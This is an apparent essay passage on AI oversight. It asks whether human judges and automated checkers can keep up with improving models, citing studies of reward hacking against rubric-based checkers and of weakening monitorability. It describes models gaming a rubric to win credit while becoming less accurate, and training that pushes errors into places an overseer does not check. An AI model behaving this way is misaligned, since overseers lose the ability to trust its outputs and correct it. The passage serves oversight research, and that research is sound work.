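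Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a setting closer to real use. They trained a model on open-ended medical and science questions, with an AI checker that marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they asked three much stronger models whether the answers really met the criteria that the checker had just begun to credit.

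In this experiment, a stronger checker mattered a great deal, and a stronger student didn't make things worse. With a weak checker, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Two larger models trained with the weak checker on the medical questions followed almost the same path as the first, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

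The strong checker had a different problem. Judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the list preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers met more of the listed criteria but had become less accurate and less concise, and applying a list carefully doesn't catch errors that the list leaves out.

These experiments all kept the evaluator fixed. An overseer who practises can adapt, but the model also adapts to her. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, points out that a one-time correction stops working after the next round of training, because training shifts the outputs towards cases the checker still gets wrong. If the shop owner learns to spot outdated statutes and her ratings help train the chatbot, the chatbot will cite fewer of them, so that skill will catch fewer errors. She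 will need to learn about the next kind of mistake from errors that somebody else has found.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening in the frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tests before release, some faster than the Institute expected.

### Why a lead might keep growing

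An overseer who falls behind may find it harder to catch up, partly because she learns from the AI's mistakes, and a better AI makes fewer of them. If she needs to see 50 mistakes to learn what they have in common, she has to judge 500 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, but 2,500 from one that is right 98% of the time. By the time the AI is that accurate, she may also have stopped checking most of its answers.

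AI that does research adds a second mechanism. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps make the next one safe and judge whether it is. If reviewers miss a mistake in one generation's work, the next generation's safety may depend on that flawed work. Agents may also invent the metrics that later research tries to improve, so a flaw in a metric would affect all the work that relies on it.

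The same paper predicts that agents will make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, a researcher would probably not put the word "scheming" in the name of a file that the tested model can see, since this could reveal the test's purpose, but an agent might. Reviewers who learned by checking human work wouldn't think to look for that. Practice should help with this mistake, which is easy to learn about once someone has pointed it out, but it would help much less with an argument that no human can follow.

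### Why it might not

Some tasks have a limit on how well they can be done. A program that already plays the counting game perfectly can't improve, and an overseer who learns the strategy will play equally well. The same is true of checking whether a quotation is genuine or a column of figures adds up. But many tasks people want to give AI, such as research or running a company, have no obvious limit within reach.

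Mechanical checks also stop a stronger system's lead over its overseer from growing, since a proof checker rejects a bad proof however persuasive the system is. Stronger systems can even help by proving properties of programs that nobody had time to prove before.

Overseers get better tools from the same progress that strengthens the systems they oversee. If the shop owner checks the new chatbot with last year's best model, part of the gap is between two successive models, and that part may stay constant while both become far more capable than she is. Engels's slopes suggest that on some tasks the overseer's side gains more from each improvement than the overseen system does. But an assistant built like the system it checks may share its blind spots, and the shop owner still has to decide what to do when the two disagree.

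Which of these arguments is right probably depends on the task. There is little reason to expect the system's lead to keep growing when a test, a proof or a source can settle the matter. The case for a growing lead is much stronger when the verdict rests on someone's opinion of a long argument, because the overseer learns slowly, her tools may be wrong about the same things as the system, and training can move errors to places she doesn't check.

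### Training judges when judgement is the problem

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is mostly about tasks of this second kind. It recommends improving human judgement directly by selecting and training judges, having agents point out the important decisions in their work, and having reviewers deliberate in a structured way. But it says these steps are likely to be insufficient, because human judgement is "fundamentally limited".

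The paper gives an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They were highly trained, and more training of the same kind would hardly have helped. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 changed their minds. The paper argues that developers can't count on this kind of correction for advanced AI, because they might not discover that a safety assessment was wrong until after they had deployed a dangerous system.

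Overseers can break a judgement into smaller ones, but the parts may still need judgement, and someone has to combine the results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their mistakes are unrelated, but it could be as high as 20% if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. A judge could check every paper competently and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion if they overlook how the papers' mistakes are related.

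The argument that training has limits is persuasive, but nobody has measured where those limits are. The paper doesn't report an experiment in which judges practised on such tasks, and the small gains in other fields came mostly from short courses and a few hours of feedback. It does suggest using problems that an expert can judge but a novice can't, and finished research whose results the AI hasn't seen.

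Researchers could use that material to test directly whether practice keeps up with improvements in the models. They would train a random half of a group of judges on one model's work, then test everyone on new work from that model and from its successor. The difference between the two halves on the first model would show how much practice helped. The drop in the untrained judges' performance from the first model to the second would show how much harder the newer system was to oversee. If the trained judges did worse on the successor than the untrained judges did on the original, a single new release would have lowered their performance by more than practice had raised it.
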